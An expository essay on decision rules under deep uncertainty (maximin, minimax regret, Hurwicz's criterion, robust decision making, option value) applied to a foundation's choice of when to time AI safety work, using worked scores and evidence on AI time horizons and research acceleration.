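Savage's alternative was minimax regret. A plan's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best that was achievable in that future, and the rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The three plans' largest regrets are 20, 60 and 15, so the foundation would choose the mixed plan, at 15. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad.

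Another approach is to treat every future as equally probable and compare the plans' average scores. The early plan has the highest average, 65, narrowly ahead of the mixed plan's 63.5.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism, also in 1951. The planner chooses a weight $\alpha$ for each plan's best outcome and gives the rest of the weight to its worst:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{best} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst}$$

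The foundation should then choose the early plan if $\alpha$ is below about 56 percent, the mixed plan if it is between 56 and 85 percent, and the late plan if it is above 85 percent. These cutoffs are 100 minus the 44 and 15 percent thresholds from the expected-loss calculation. They correspond because all three plans do worst when AI arrives early, so the weight on the worst outcome plays the same role as the probability of early arrival.

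| Rule | Early plan | Late plan | Mixed plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst score) | 60 | 0 | 45 | Early |
| Equal weights (average score) | 65 | 45 | 63.5 | Early |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 20 | 60 | 15 | Mixed |
| Hurwicz, 70% weight on the best outcome | 67 | 63 | 70.9 | Mixed |
| Expected score, 10% chance of early arrival | 69 | 81 | 78.3 | Late |

Every plan ranks best under at least one rule, and a planner who wants a particular plan can usually find a respectable rule to support it, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

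### What each rule takes for granted

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules of this kind by which axioms, or basic conditions, they satisfy. Three of these conditions show the main weaknesses of the rules in the table.

The choice of plan shouldn't depend on how finely the planner divides up the futures, but under equal weighting it can. If the foundation splits "late" into "the 2040s" and "after 2050", with the same scores in both, the weight on early arrival falls from a half to a third, and the mixed plan comes out ahead. If it splits "late" into six periods, the late plan wins.

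A gain or loss that is the same under every plan shouldn't matter either, because no choice can affect it. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate this principle. Suppose an unrelated disaster would take 100 points off every plan if AI arrived late. The worst scores would become −30 for the early plan, −10 for the late plan and −18 for the mixed plan, and maximin would switch from the early plan to the late one. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same problem in energy planning. A planner who used maximin to decide how many power stations Britain needs would have to know the cost of converting homes to hydrogen heating, even though the power stations don't affect that cost. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares plans only within the same future.

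Finally, adding a plan that the planner rejects shouldn't change which of the other plans ranks highest. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and minimax regret violates it.

| Rule | Splitting a future in two | The same gain or loss for every plan in one future | Adding a plan that the rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
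| Hurwicz | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Equal weights | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Minimax regret | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Expected score with stated probabilities | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the rule that uses probabilities passes all three tests, and more general proofs show that this isn't an accident of the tests chosen here. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable-looking axioms must act as if they were maximising expected value for some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove a narrower result for regret. With at least three options, any well-behaved rule that uses only regrets and ignores rejected plans is equivalent to minimising expected cost. They also give an example with three futures in which no probabilities would justify the choice prescribed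 by minimax regret.

Some theorists instead defend Hurwicz's rule. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, regards the violations by equal weighting and minimax regret as convincing grounds for rejecting both rules under complete ignorance. It cites a proof by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow that, under a few plausible conditions, only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) goes through the proof and points out that its conditions come close to contradicting one another. They become inconsistent if we add that an option should be preferred when it is better in one future and worse in none.

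Hurwicz's rule uses only a plan's best and worst outcomes, which is a serious defect for AI timelines. Suppose the foundation adds a third future, in which AI arrives in the early 2030s. Plan A scores 0 if AI comes early, 10 if it comes in the early 2030s and 90 if it comes late. Plan B scores 0, 80 and 90. The plans tie under Hurwicz's rule because their best and worst outcomes are the same. But Plan B is never worse, and it is far better if AI arrives in the early 2030s, to which 80,000 Hours gives almost a third of the probability.

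### How a rejected plan can change the choice

Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would score 90 if AI arrived early and 10 if it arrived late. The programme loses under maximin, equal weights and expected value at 10 percent. It also loses under minimax regret, because its regret is 80 if AI arrives late. But adding it to the options raises the best achievable score for an early arrival from 60 to 90, which adds 30 points to every other plan's regret in that case.

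| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret before | Largest regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Late plan | 90 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Mixed plan | 45 | 8 | 15 | 45 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 80 | – | 80 |

Minimax regret now favours the early plan instead of the mixed one. Any programme score above 65 in an early arrival would have the same effect.

Even with the original three plans, minimax regret recommends the mixed plan only because the late plan, which it ranks last, is on the list. If the foundation drops the late plan, the best achievable score if AI arrives late falls from 90 to 82. The early plan's largest regret is then 12 and the mixed plan's is 15, so minimax regret recommends the early plan instead.

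The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a plan is the best one in at least one future, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitable scores. So when a public body uses the rule to choose between projects, a firm can influence the result by submitting a proposal it doesn't expect to win. The foundation has some protection because its scores stop at 100. No added option could make the late plan win, since its regret if AI arrives early is at least 60 and the early plan's regret can never exceed 40. But an added option could easily move the choice from the mixed plan to the early one.

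Manski's earlier *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reviews several replies from defenders of minimax regret. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that nobody can judge a rule by such axioms without considering the context of the decision. Manski himself replies that a violation matters only if it makes people worse off. In this sense the violation does no harm, because when minimax regret gives a single answer, no other plan does at least as well in every future.

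Jörg Stoye, another economist, found a weaker condition that minimax regret does satisfy. A new plan can change the choice between the old ones only if it is strictly the best plan in at least one future. A plan that scored 50 in both futures could therefore never affect the foundation's choice. Theorists still build on this condition. For example, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses it to develop a version of minimax regret for people who receive data over time.

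Another, more intuitive reply is that if the crash programme is real, the foundation could score 90 if AI arrives early, so the mixed plan would give up 45 points in that case, not 15. The programme is then relevant even though nobody wants it. This reply works for programmes the foundation could carry out, but not for one that somebody invented to influence the result or one that needs a thousand engineers the foundation can't hire. A planner who uses minimax regret should fix the list of feasible plans before anyone calculates scores, then check whether removing any rejected plan changes the result.

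Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median plan instead of the best one, so that extreme scores have less influence. This doesn't help the foundation much. When the crash programme is on the list, the early plan still beats the mixed plan, because its largest shortfall is 6 and the mixed plan's is 7.5. But exaggerating the programme's merits would no longer have any effect.

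Hurwicz's rule ignores rejected plans, but it treats the crash programme strangely. It chooses the programme if the weight on the best outcome is between 81 and 100 percent. The programme and the late plan both have a best score of 90, but the rule ranks the programme higher because its worst score is 10 and the late plan's is 0. But the programme scores 90 only if AI arrives early. Someone who believes that AI will almost certainly arrive late should expect a score close to 10 from the programme and close to 90 from the late plan.

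The cause is an assumption called symmetry, that the planner has no more reason to expect one future than another. Maximin and minimax regret both imply it, according to *Maximin Safety* (2015), and so does equal weighting. The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about which future is coming, but people who forecast AI know something about it.

### When the budget can be divided

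Minimax regret has one advantage that expected value lacks, which is a built-in preference for hedging. Suppose the foundation has no ready-made mixed plan but can divide its money between the early and late plans, and each plan's results are proportional to the money it gets. Expected value would put the whole budget into one of them, except at the 25 percent threshold. Maximin would put everything into the early plan. Minimax regret divides the money so that the regret is the same in both futures, which gives the early plan the share

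$$\frac{C_{\text{early}}}{C_{\text{early}} + C_{\text{late}}} = \frac{60}{60+20} = 75\%$$

The regret is then 15 whether AI arrives early or late. Manski derives a formula of this form for a planner who assigns patients to two treatments without knowing which works better. He argues that dividing the patients reduces the largest possible mistake but makes a small mistake certain.

Anderson and Zachary regard the same tendency as a fault. Their example, adapted to AI, has two identical safeguards. Leaving out either one causes a loss of 4 if AI arrives early, and buying it causes a loss of 3 if AI arrives late. A planner who considers each safeguard separately buys it, because 3 is less than 4. But when the planner considers them together, the largest possible loss is 6 from buying both, 8 from buying neither, and 4 from buying one. So the rule recommends buying one, even though the safeguards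 are unrelated. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the planner cares about the total loss, as a foundation with one budget probably does. An official following the rule would buy both safeguards if approving them one at a time, but only one if approving them as a package.

### Extreme futures can settle the answer

Public bodies favor minimax regret partly because they don't have to defend a set of probabilities when they use it. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. But the rule requires a list of possible futures, and one or two of them can determine the result.

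Anderson and Zachary show this with a case from Great Britain. In 2015 the electricity system operator had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It valued each megawatt-hour of electricity that customers needed and didn't get at £17,000, and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000. It considered 19 scenarios, made up of five core scenarios and 14 variations, such as a severe winter. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. It gives the same answer when applied to only the two most extreme variations, so the other 17 scenarios, including all five core ones, had no influence. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

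This follows from a general result. When a planner chooses a single quantity, such as capacity, and the costs are reasonably well behaved, two scenarios at most determine the minimax answer. A date to be ready by is also a single quantity. If each year of lateness costs $a$ and each year of earliness costs $b$, and AI could arrive at any time between dates $E$ and $L$, minimax regret recommends the date

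$$q = \frac{aE + bL}{a+b}$$

The two-peaked timeline in the previous section ran from the start of 2027 to the start of 2046. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the formula gives the autumn of 2031, in the middle of the six years when AI has no chance of arriving. Minimizing expected cost gave mid-2028. If someone insists that AI might arrive as late as 2100, the formula delays the safeguard to the spring of 2045, more than thirteen years later, even if everybody thinks such a late arrival very improbable.

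Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing extreme scenarios. For AI, choosing the scenarios looks like the harder problem. Forecasters disagree at least as much about the latest date worth considering as they do about the chance of arrival by 2030, and they have thought less about the latest date.

### Using a range of probabilities

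A planner who can't trust any single probability can use a set of them, and economists and statisticians have developed versions of both minimax rules for this case. In the maximin version, called maxmin expected utility, the planner calculates each plan's expected score at every probability in the set and picks the plan whose lowest expected score is highest. In the regret version, the planner picks the plan whose highest expected regret is lowest.

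If the foundation trusts only the range from Ord's 20 percent to Todd's 40 percent, both versions lead to the mixed plan, because that plan is the best choice at every probability in the range.

A wider range brings back some disagreement. Say the foundation considers everything from 10 percent, for people with long timelines, to 65 percent, the top of Todd's day-to-day swings. Each of the three plans is now best somewhere in the range. All of them do worse when AI comes early, so the maximin version looks only at 65 percent, where the early plan's expected score is 63.5 and the mixed plan's is 58. It chooses the early plan. The regret version considers both ends:

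| Plan | Lowest expected score | Highest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 63.5 (at 65%) | 18 (at 10%) |
| Late plan | 31.5 (at 65%) | 39 (at 65%) |
| Mixed plan | 58 (at 65%) | 12.6 (at 65%) |

The regret version chooses the mixed plan, as minimax regret did without any probabilities. It seems better here than the maximin version, under which a single forecaster with very short timelines could determine the plan for everyone, while forecasters with long timelines would have no influence.

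The regret version still depends on which plans are being compared. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example of a player whose probability for an opponent's move could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent. She is indifferent between three actions, but when one becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. The maximin version never produces such changes.

A narrower range of probabilities reduces the problem, however. Adding the crash programme to the list increases the expected regret of the early plan and the mixed plan by the same amount at any given probability. So if the mixed plan is better at every probability in the range, no addition to the list can put the early plan ahead. With a range of 20 to 40 percent, the mixed plan stays ahead, with a highest expected regret of 22.8 against the early plan's 24, but with a range of 10 to 65 percent, the early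 plan overtakes it.

A planner may also find some probabilities in the range more credible than others. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a rule that accounts for this by multiplying the expected regret at each probability by a weight. If the foundation gave full weight to probabilities between 20 and 40 percent and half weight to the rest of the wide range, the mixed plan would again be the best choice under this rule, even with the crash programme among the options.

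Planners who don't want to assign numerical probabilities can compare scenarios instead. Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping scenarios around a few core ones and stating only that each extreme scenario is less probable than the core scenario in its group. A scenario in which AI arrives in 2100 could then no longer determine the planning date by itself. For AI timelines, a range with rough weights seems the most defensible of these approaches, since it uses what forecasters know without requiring them to agree. The range is still a judgement, so the foundation should at least report whether a wider range would change its choice.

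### Robust decision making, step by step

So far the foundation has had two futures and a table of known scores. Real planners face many uncertain factors at once and don't know how each plan would perform. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) for this situation, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) presented it at book length in *Shaping the next one hundred years*. Planners use RDM to look for robust plans, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world, and that computers are more useful for testing plans than for forecasting which future will come.

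The method has five steps, which analysts repeat as often as they need to:

1. **Propose plans.** The people responsible for the decision list the options they are considering and say what they want to achieve.
2. **Simulate many futures.** Analysts build a model that turns a plan and a set of assumptions into an outcome. They run it hundreds or thousands of times, varying each uncertain assumption within a plausible range.
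3. **Find where each plan fails.** A search program looks for the combinations of assumptions under which a plan misses its goals.
4. **Revise.** The planners change the plans to deal with those failures, or propose new ones, and the analysts test them again.
5. **Compare the trade-offs.** The planners see what each surviving plan gains and gives up in different futures, and choose.

Lempert and Popper describe a division of labour in which people suggest plans that might be robust and the computer searches for futures in which those plans would fail.

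The foundation could apply the method on a small scale. Suppose it counts any regret above 20 as a failure and treats two of its scores as guesses. If AI arrives late, the early plan might score from 50 to 85, depending on how quickly its hurried work becomes outdated. If AI arrives early, the mixed plan might score from 15 to 50, depending on how much of its emergency work is finished by then. The late plan fails whenever AI arrives early. The early plan fails if AI arrives late and the plan scores below 70. The mixed plan fails only if AI arrives early and too little of the emergency work is finished for the plan to score at least 40.

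The foundation could therefore revise the mixed plan to pay for a basic version of each safeguard first and leave the improvements for later. Say this guarantees a score of at least 42 if AI comes early but lowers the score from 82 to 79 if it comes late. The plan's regret is then at most 18 in an early arrival and 11 in a late one, so it no longer fails anywhere. The foundation still has to decide whether that guarantee is worth losing three points in a late arrival, but this is much easier than predicting when AI will arrive.

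### A climate policy example

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-saving technology. The study compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone and both together. Its model simulated a varied population of energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and the climate and so influenced what other users did later.

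Robalino and Lempert fixed some assumptions at a single value, such as the 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. They gave others a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for a measure of how strongly energy costs affect economic growth. There were too many combinations to test, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 that represented the rest. They then identified the five assumptions that mattered most for the decision, varied those and held the others at their average values. They measured a policy's regret in each future.

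The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either energy technologies became more profitable as more people used them or people learned about a technology by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at this point, to map which policy was better for different chances that climate damage would be high and that the economy would have these features. The combined policy was better when both chances were moderate or large. Somebody who couldn't give an exact probability for either could still use the map if they knew which region of it they were in.

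An AI planner would benefit from a map like this, with the chance of early arrival on one axis and perhaps the share of early work that stays useful on the other. But finished applications of RDM to AI policy are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to RDM and a 2025 study that used RDM to evaluate British state support for nuclear power. A LessWrong post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, proposes using existing RDM software to generate thousands of AI scenarios and design policies that perform well in almost all of them.

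Other work shares RDM's outlook but gives only general advice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty and should be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it quickly. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects, to be ready to adapt their plans. This is closer to robust planning than to the maximin rule its title suggests.

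The second step is probably one reason for the shortage. Climate analysts have models, however imperfect, that connect a tax to emissions and emissions to damage. Nobody has a comparable model that connects, say, a law on AI testing to the chance that people keep control of AI. A simulation that ran 1,611 invented relationships would look more rigorous than the foundation's small table but would rest on no more evidence.

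### Are robust plans mediocre?

Critics often complain that robust plans do tolerably in every future without doing well in any of them. The mixed plan is indeed second best in both of the foundation's futures. How much this matters depends on what "robust" means, and RDM's users define it in at least two ways.

Some analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) measure robustness by regret, as Robalino and Lempert did. Regret compares a plan with the best plan in each future, so a mediocre plan can't easily pass. If the mixed plan needed a minimum scale and scored only 10 when AI arrived early, its regret there would be 50 and the early plan would replace it. This version of RDM depends on the list of plans more than usual, because the method keeps adding new ones. The damage is limited because the planners see how each plan performs in each future and choose for themselves. Lempert and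 his colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM does not determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs.

Others prefer "robust satisficing". Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend that people decide what outcome would be good enough and then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. The complaint has more force here, because the choice of plan depends on what score counts as good enough. If the foundation accepts a score of 45, the early and mixed plans both pass in both futures. At 50, only the early plan does. At 65, all three plans pass if AI arrives late, and none passes if it arrives early. At 85, only the late plan passes, and only if AI arrives late. Raising the threshold from 50 to 85 would therefore move the foundation from the early plan to the late one, even if its beliefs about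 AI stayed the same.

Satisficing makes the most sense when a real threshold exists, such as the level of security that would keep a hostile government from stealing a model. Improvements beyond that level might add little, and falling short would be a disaster. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a "good enough" option when they could look for the most robust one. They find a possible defence in approval voting, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. A planner can treat each possible future as a voter that approves every plan that does well enough in it. Satisficing might then inherit some of the advantages of approval voting.

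### Who chooses the futures

The more basic worry is that RDM relies on unstated probabilities. If analysts judge a plan by the share of simulated futures in which it succeeds, they are treating that share as a probability. If they spread the arrival of AI evenly over the fifty years from 2027, AI arrives before 2030 in 6 percent of the futures. If they spread it over twenty years, the figure is 15 percent, and a plan that depends on having until 2030 looks noticeably worse. Giving two futures equal weight has the same weakness. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may have an answer, but the simplest way for analysts to avoid it is to report the conditions under which a plan fails, rather than count futures, and let the planners judge how probable those conditions are.

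Someone still has to decide which futures to simulate. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of such methods concedes that the charge of arbitrariness is justified, but replies that techniques exist for selecting relevant scenarios. RDM addresses this problem more fully than the simpler rules do. After the main analysis, its users search the full range of assumptions for cases that would overturn their recommendation, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes expect people to add new futures as they learn what matters. In the British electricity case, by contrast, the list of futures was fixed, and two of them determined the answer.

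No search can find a future that lies outside the model, though. Manski makes the same point about decision theory in general, which assumes the planner can list everything that might happen. If a model varies the date AI arrives but always has it arrive all at once, a search will never show that a plan fails when AI automates research ten years before everything else. People who disagree about AI are more likely to notice such a gap than people who share a view. Before running any simulations, the foundation should therefore ask both forecasters with short timelines and forecasters with long ones to add the futures in which they think its preferred plan would fail.

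## When to wait for more evidence and when to keep options open

The foundation could wait a year, see what AI can do by then, and use a better forecast to choose a plan. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for dams, factories and carbon emissions. They call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the basic case in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner must decide whether to build on wild land without knowing how much people will value it later. Nobody can restore the land after construction, but a planner who waits can still build. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should therefore reduce the expected benefits of building to account for the lost choice, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result that year in *Investment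 Decisions Under Uncertainty* and named it the "irreversibility effect". A planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives an example. A firm can build a factory for \$1,600 that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for \$200 now, and next year the price will move to either \$300 or \$100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth \$600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth \$773. Waiting is worth more because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money, even though it gives up a year of sales.

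This result assumes that the opportunity will still be there next year. If there is more than about a 22 percent chance that a competitor will take the whole market in the meantime, the firm should build at once, because a 78 percent chance of \$773 is worth only about \$600, the same as building now. AI planners also often risk losing an opportunity by waiting.

### When both choices are irreversible

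In Arrow and Fisher's example, only one of the two choices is permanent. With AI, acting now and waiting can both have permanent effects, and when they do, a rule of avoiding the irreversible option doesn't help a foundation choose between them. A foundation that acts now spends money it can't recover, and if AI comes late, it may also lose credibility and the years its staff could have spent on slower work. If it waits, AI may pass the point at which safeguards could still be added.

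*Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, 2003) treats the precautionary principle as a problem of learning over time. The principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing measures against serious harm. Planners who expect to know more later have a reason to keep their options open, which may require strict measures now. They also have a reason to do less now, because they will be able to target their efforts better later. Which reason is stronger depends on the problem and on attitudes to risk. So planners can't justify either waiting or acting by saying they will know more soon, unless they also say what would be lost in the meantime.

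Irreversibility matters only if the planner might later want to reverse the decision. A foundation can't recover the money it spends on a laboratory that tests AI systems, but this matters little if it would still want the laboratory in 2040. But if an export control pushes a rival to build its own chip industry, a government that comes to regret the control can't undo that effect by repealing it.

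### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose the foundation gives early arrival a 30 percent chance. The mixed plan then has the lowest expected regret of the three plans, at 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 8 = 10.1. If the foundation knew when AI would arrive, it would always choose the right plan and have no regret. Perfect information is therefore worth 10.1 points, the most any forecast can be worth.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose that after a year the foundation will see a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, whether AI arrives early or late. The signal will point to early arrival with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 percent. If it does, the chance of early arrival rises from 30 percent to 0.24/0.38, or 63 percent, and the foundation should choose the early plan. If the signal points to late arrival, the chance of early arrival falls to 0.06/0.62, or just under 10 percent,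 and the late plan is best.

The foundation can still go wrong in two ways. It chooses the early plan in a late arrival 14 percent of the time and the late plan in an early arrival 6 percent of the time. Its expected regret is

$$0.14 \times 20 + 0.06 \times 60 = 6.4$$

The signal is therefore worth 10.1 − 6.4 = 3.7 points. If waiting for it loses $d$ points when AI arrives early, the expected loss from waiting is $0.3d$, so waiting makes sense only if $d$ is below about 12. The early plan achieves only 60 points when AI arrives early, so losing a fifth of that to delay would cancel nearly all the benefit.

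| How often the signal is right | Value of the signal | Largest loss from waiting, if AI comes early, that is worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 12 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 23 |
| 100% | 10.1 | 34 |

Information has value only if it might change a decision. A signal that is right 65 percent of the time is worthless here, even though it provides some evidence about the future, because the foundation would choose the mixed plan whatever the signal showed.

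Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that most updates to timeline forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan that changes with every small update is probably too fragile. She had seen people drop projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. People who replied to her listed decisions that better forecasts would change, such as whether to go to graduate school, which US political party to learn to work with, and when philanthropists should spend their money. Both sides can be right, since the same news may change which degree a student chooses without affecting a campaigner who would ask for a pause anyway.

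An indicator's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its value, because false reassurance does the foundation three times as much damage as a false alarm. Suppose one indicator catches 95 percent of early arrivals but gives a false alarm in 35 percent of late ones. Another catches only 65 percent of early arrivals but gives a false alarm in just 5 percent of late ones. The first is right 74 percent of the time and the second 86 percent, yet the first is worth 4.3 points to the foundation and the second 3.1. The foundation should look for indicators that rarely miss early arrivals.

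### Which evidence could arrive in time

Early in 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a fast and a slow path to AI that could replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity, and listed signs that would tell the two paths apart. It predicted that the fast path would bring major progress on more or less all of the signs during 2026. The table adapts some of these signs to what is now known.

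| Indicator | Points to early arrival | Points to late arrival | When it could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizons | Keep doubling every few months, in real work too | Level off, or real work falls further behind | Now |
| Automation of AI research | Progress keeps getting faster | The speed-up stops growing | Now, but mostly inside AI companies |
| Tasks that need judgement | AI catches up with people | AI improves mainly at checkable tasks | Now |
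| Compute growth | Continues at about threefold a year | Falls towards 50 percent a year | From about 2028 |

METR estimates an AI's time horizon by measuring or estimating how long each task takes a human expert, then fitting a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from that length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure, which makes planning more difficult.

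Measurements of AI time horizons can be very imprecise near the limit of what the tests cover. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. Weeks later, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval was barely above the previous best model's time horizon, and the top was far above the high end of her forecast for December.

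The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that much in a little over four months, so the error would hardly matter to someone choosing between 2028 and 2040.

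A bigger problem is that the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon measured on test tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam compared test horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data and found a large gap, adding that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that gap keeps widening, it will be good evidence for later arrival, even if the benchmark trend holds.

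**Tasks that need judgement** currently give the clearest evidence for the slow path. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for whether a research direction is promising. Judgement is a useful indicator because AI that takes over research will presumably need it, though models' judgement could improve quickly if someone finds a way to train it.

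**Automation of AI research.** According to the 2025 list, this was probably the most important question, and outsiders were unlikely to be able to see the answer. Outsiders were nearly unable to see it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed took a small team eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

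Even with that access, the evidence was hard to read. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In July, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, had calculated that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implied that its researchers were at least twice as productive, but some of his METR colleagues rejected the reasoning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, Todd thought that a burst of progress was more likely caused by a much larger model than by AI speeding up research.

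People can also use the same number for different things. In the 2025 list's slow scenario, AI makes human researchers about twice as fast and still doesn't transform the world by 2035. METR's factor of two applies to the pace of AI progress. That is a much larger effect, because progress also depends on computing power and other things that faster researchers can't supply. Anyone who had written down "AI doubles the speed of research" as a warning sign would have had to decide in November which one they meant.

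**Compute growth** is the easiest of the four to observe, but a slowdown will probably come too late to guide the first decision. Forecasters expect it to start only around 2028 or 2029, when much of the period in which AI might arrive early will be over. Orders for lithography machines and new power stations could show a slowdown sooner, since both take years to build. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. That slowdown has not appeared so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

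### Will the uncertainty resolve before AI arrives?

Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI timelines very probably won't resolve early enough to wait for. In his Forethought essay, he argues that waiting for certainty is itself a poor choice, because only blunt and ineffective responses will be left by the time it comes.

The forecasts of November 2026 seem at first to contradict his claim. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures group, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's report, so evidence can apparently move forecasts a long way before such an AI arrives.

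But if the group is right, the warning came at most fourteen months ahead. That is enough time to fund existing teams or tighten a company's security, but not to found a research field or, in most countries, to set up a regulator. This is close to what Ord described.

The report also settled less than its headline forecast suggests. Lifland and colleagues' various extrapolations gave dates for a superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they couldn't firmly explain why their earlier model had been so wrong. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected something similar. Davidson explains that a twofold speed-up from extra AI labour refutes some economists' claim that a lack of compute would already be holding research back. It leaves open the view he always considered more plausible, that compute becomes the limit later.

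The foundation can work out how strong the evidence must be to change its plan. Starting from 30 percent, it should switch from the mixed plan to the early plan if the evidence is at least 1.9 times as probable in an early arrival as in a late one. It should switch to the late plan if the evidence is at least 2.4 times as probable in a late arrival as in an early one. Someone who thinks automated research leads quickly to everything else would put the early-to-late ratio for METR's finding well above 1.9 and switch to the early plan. Someone who expects AI research to speed up soon in any case, and then to stall for lack of factories and real-world data, would put the ratio close to 1 and keep the mixed plan. So two planners who start from the same probability can reasonably make different decisions after seeing the November evidence.

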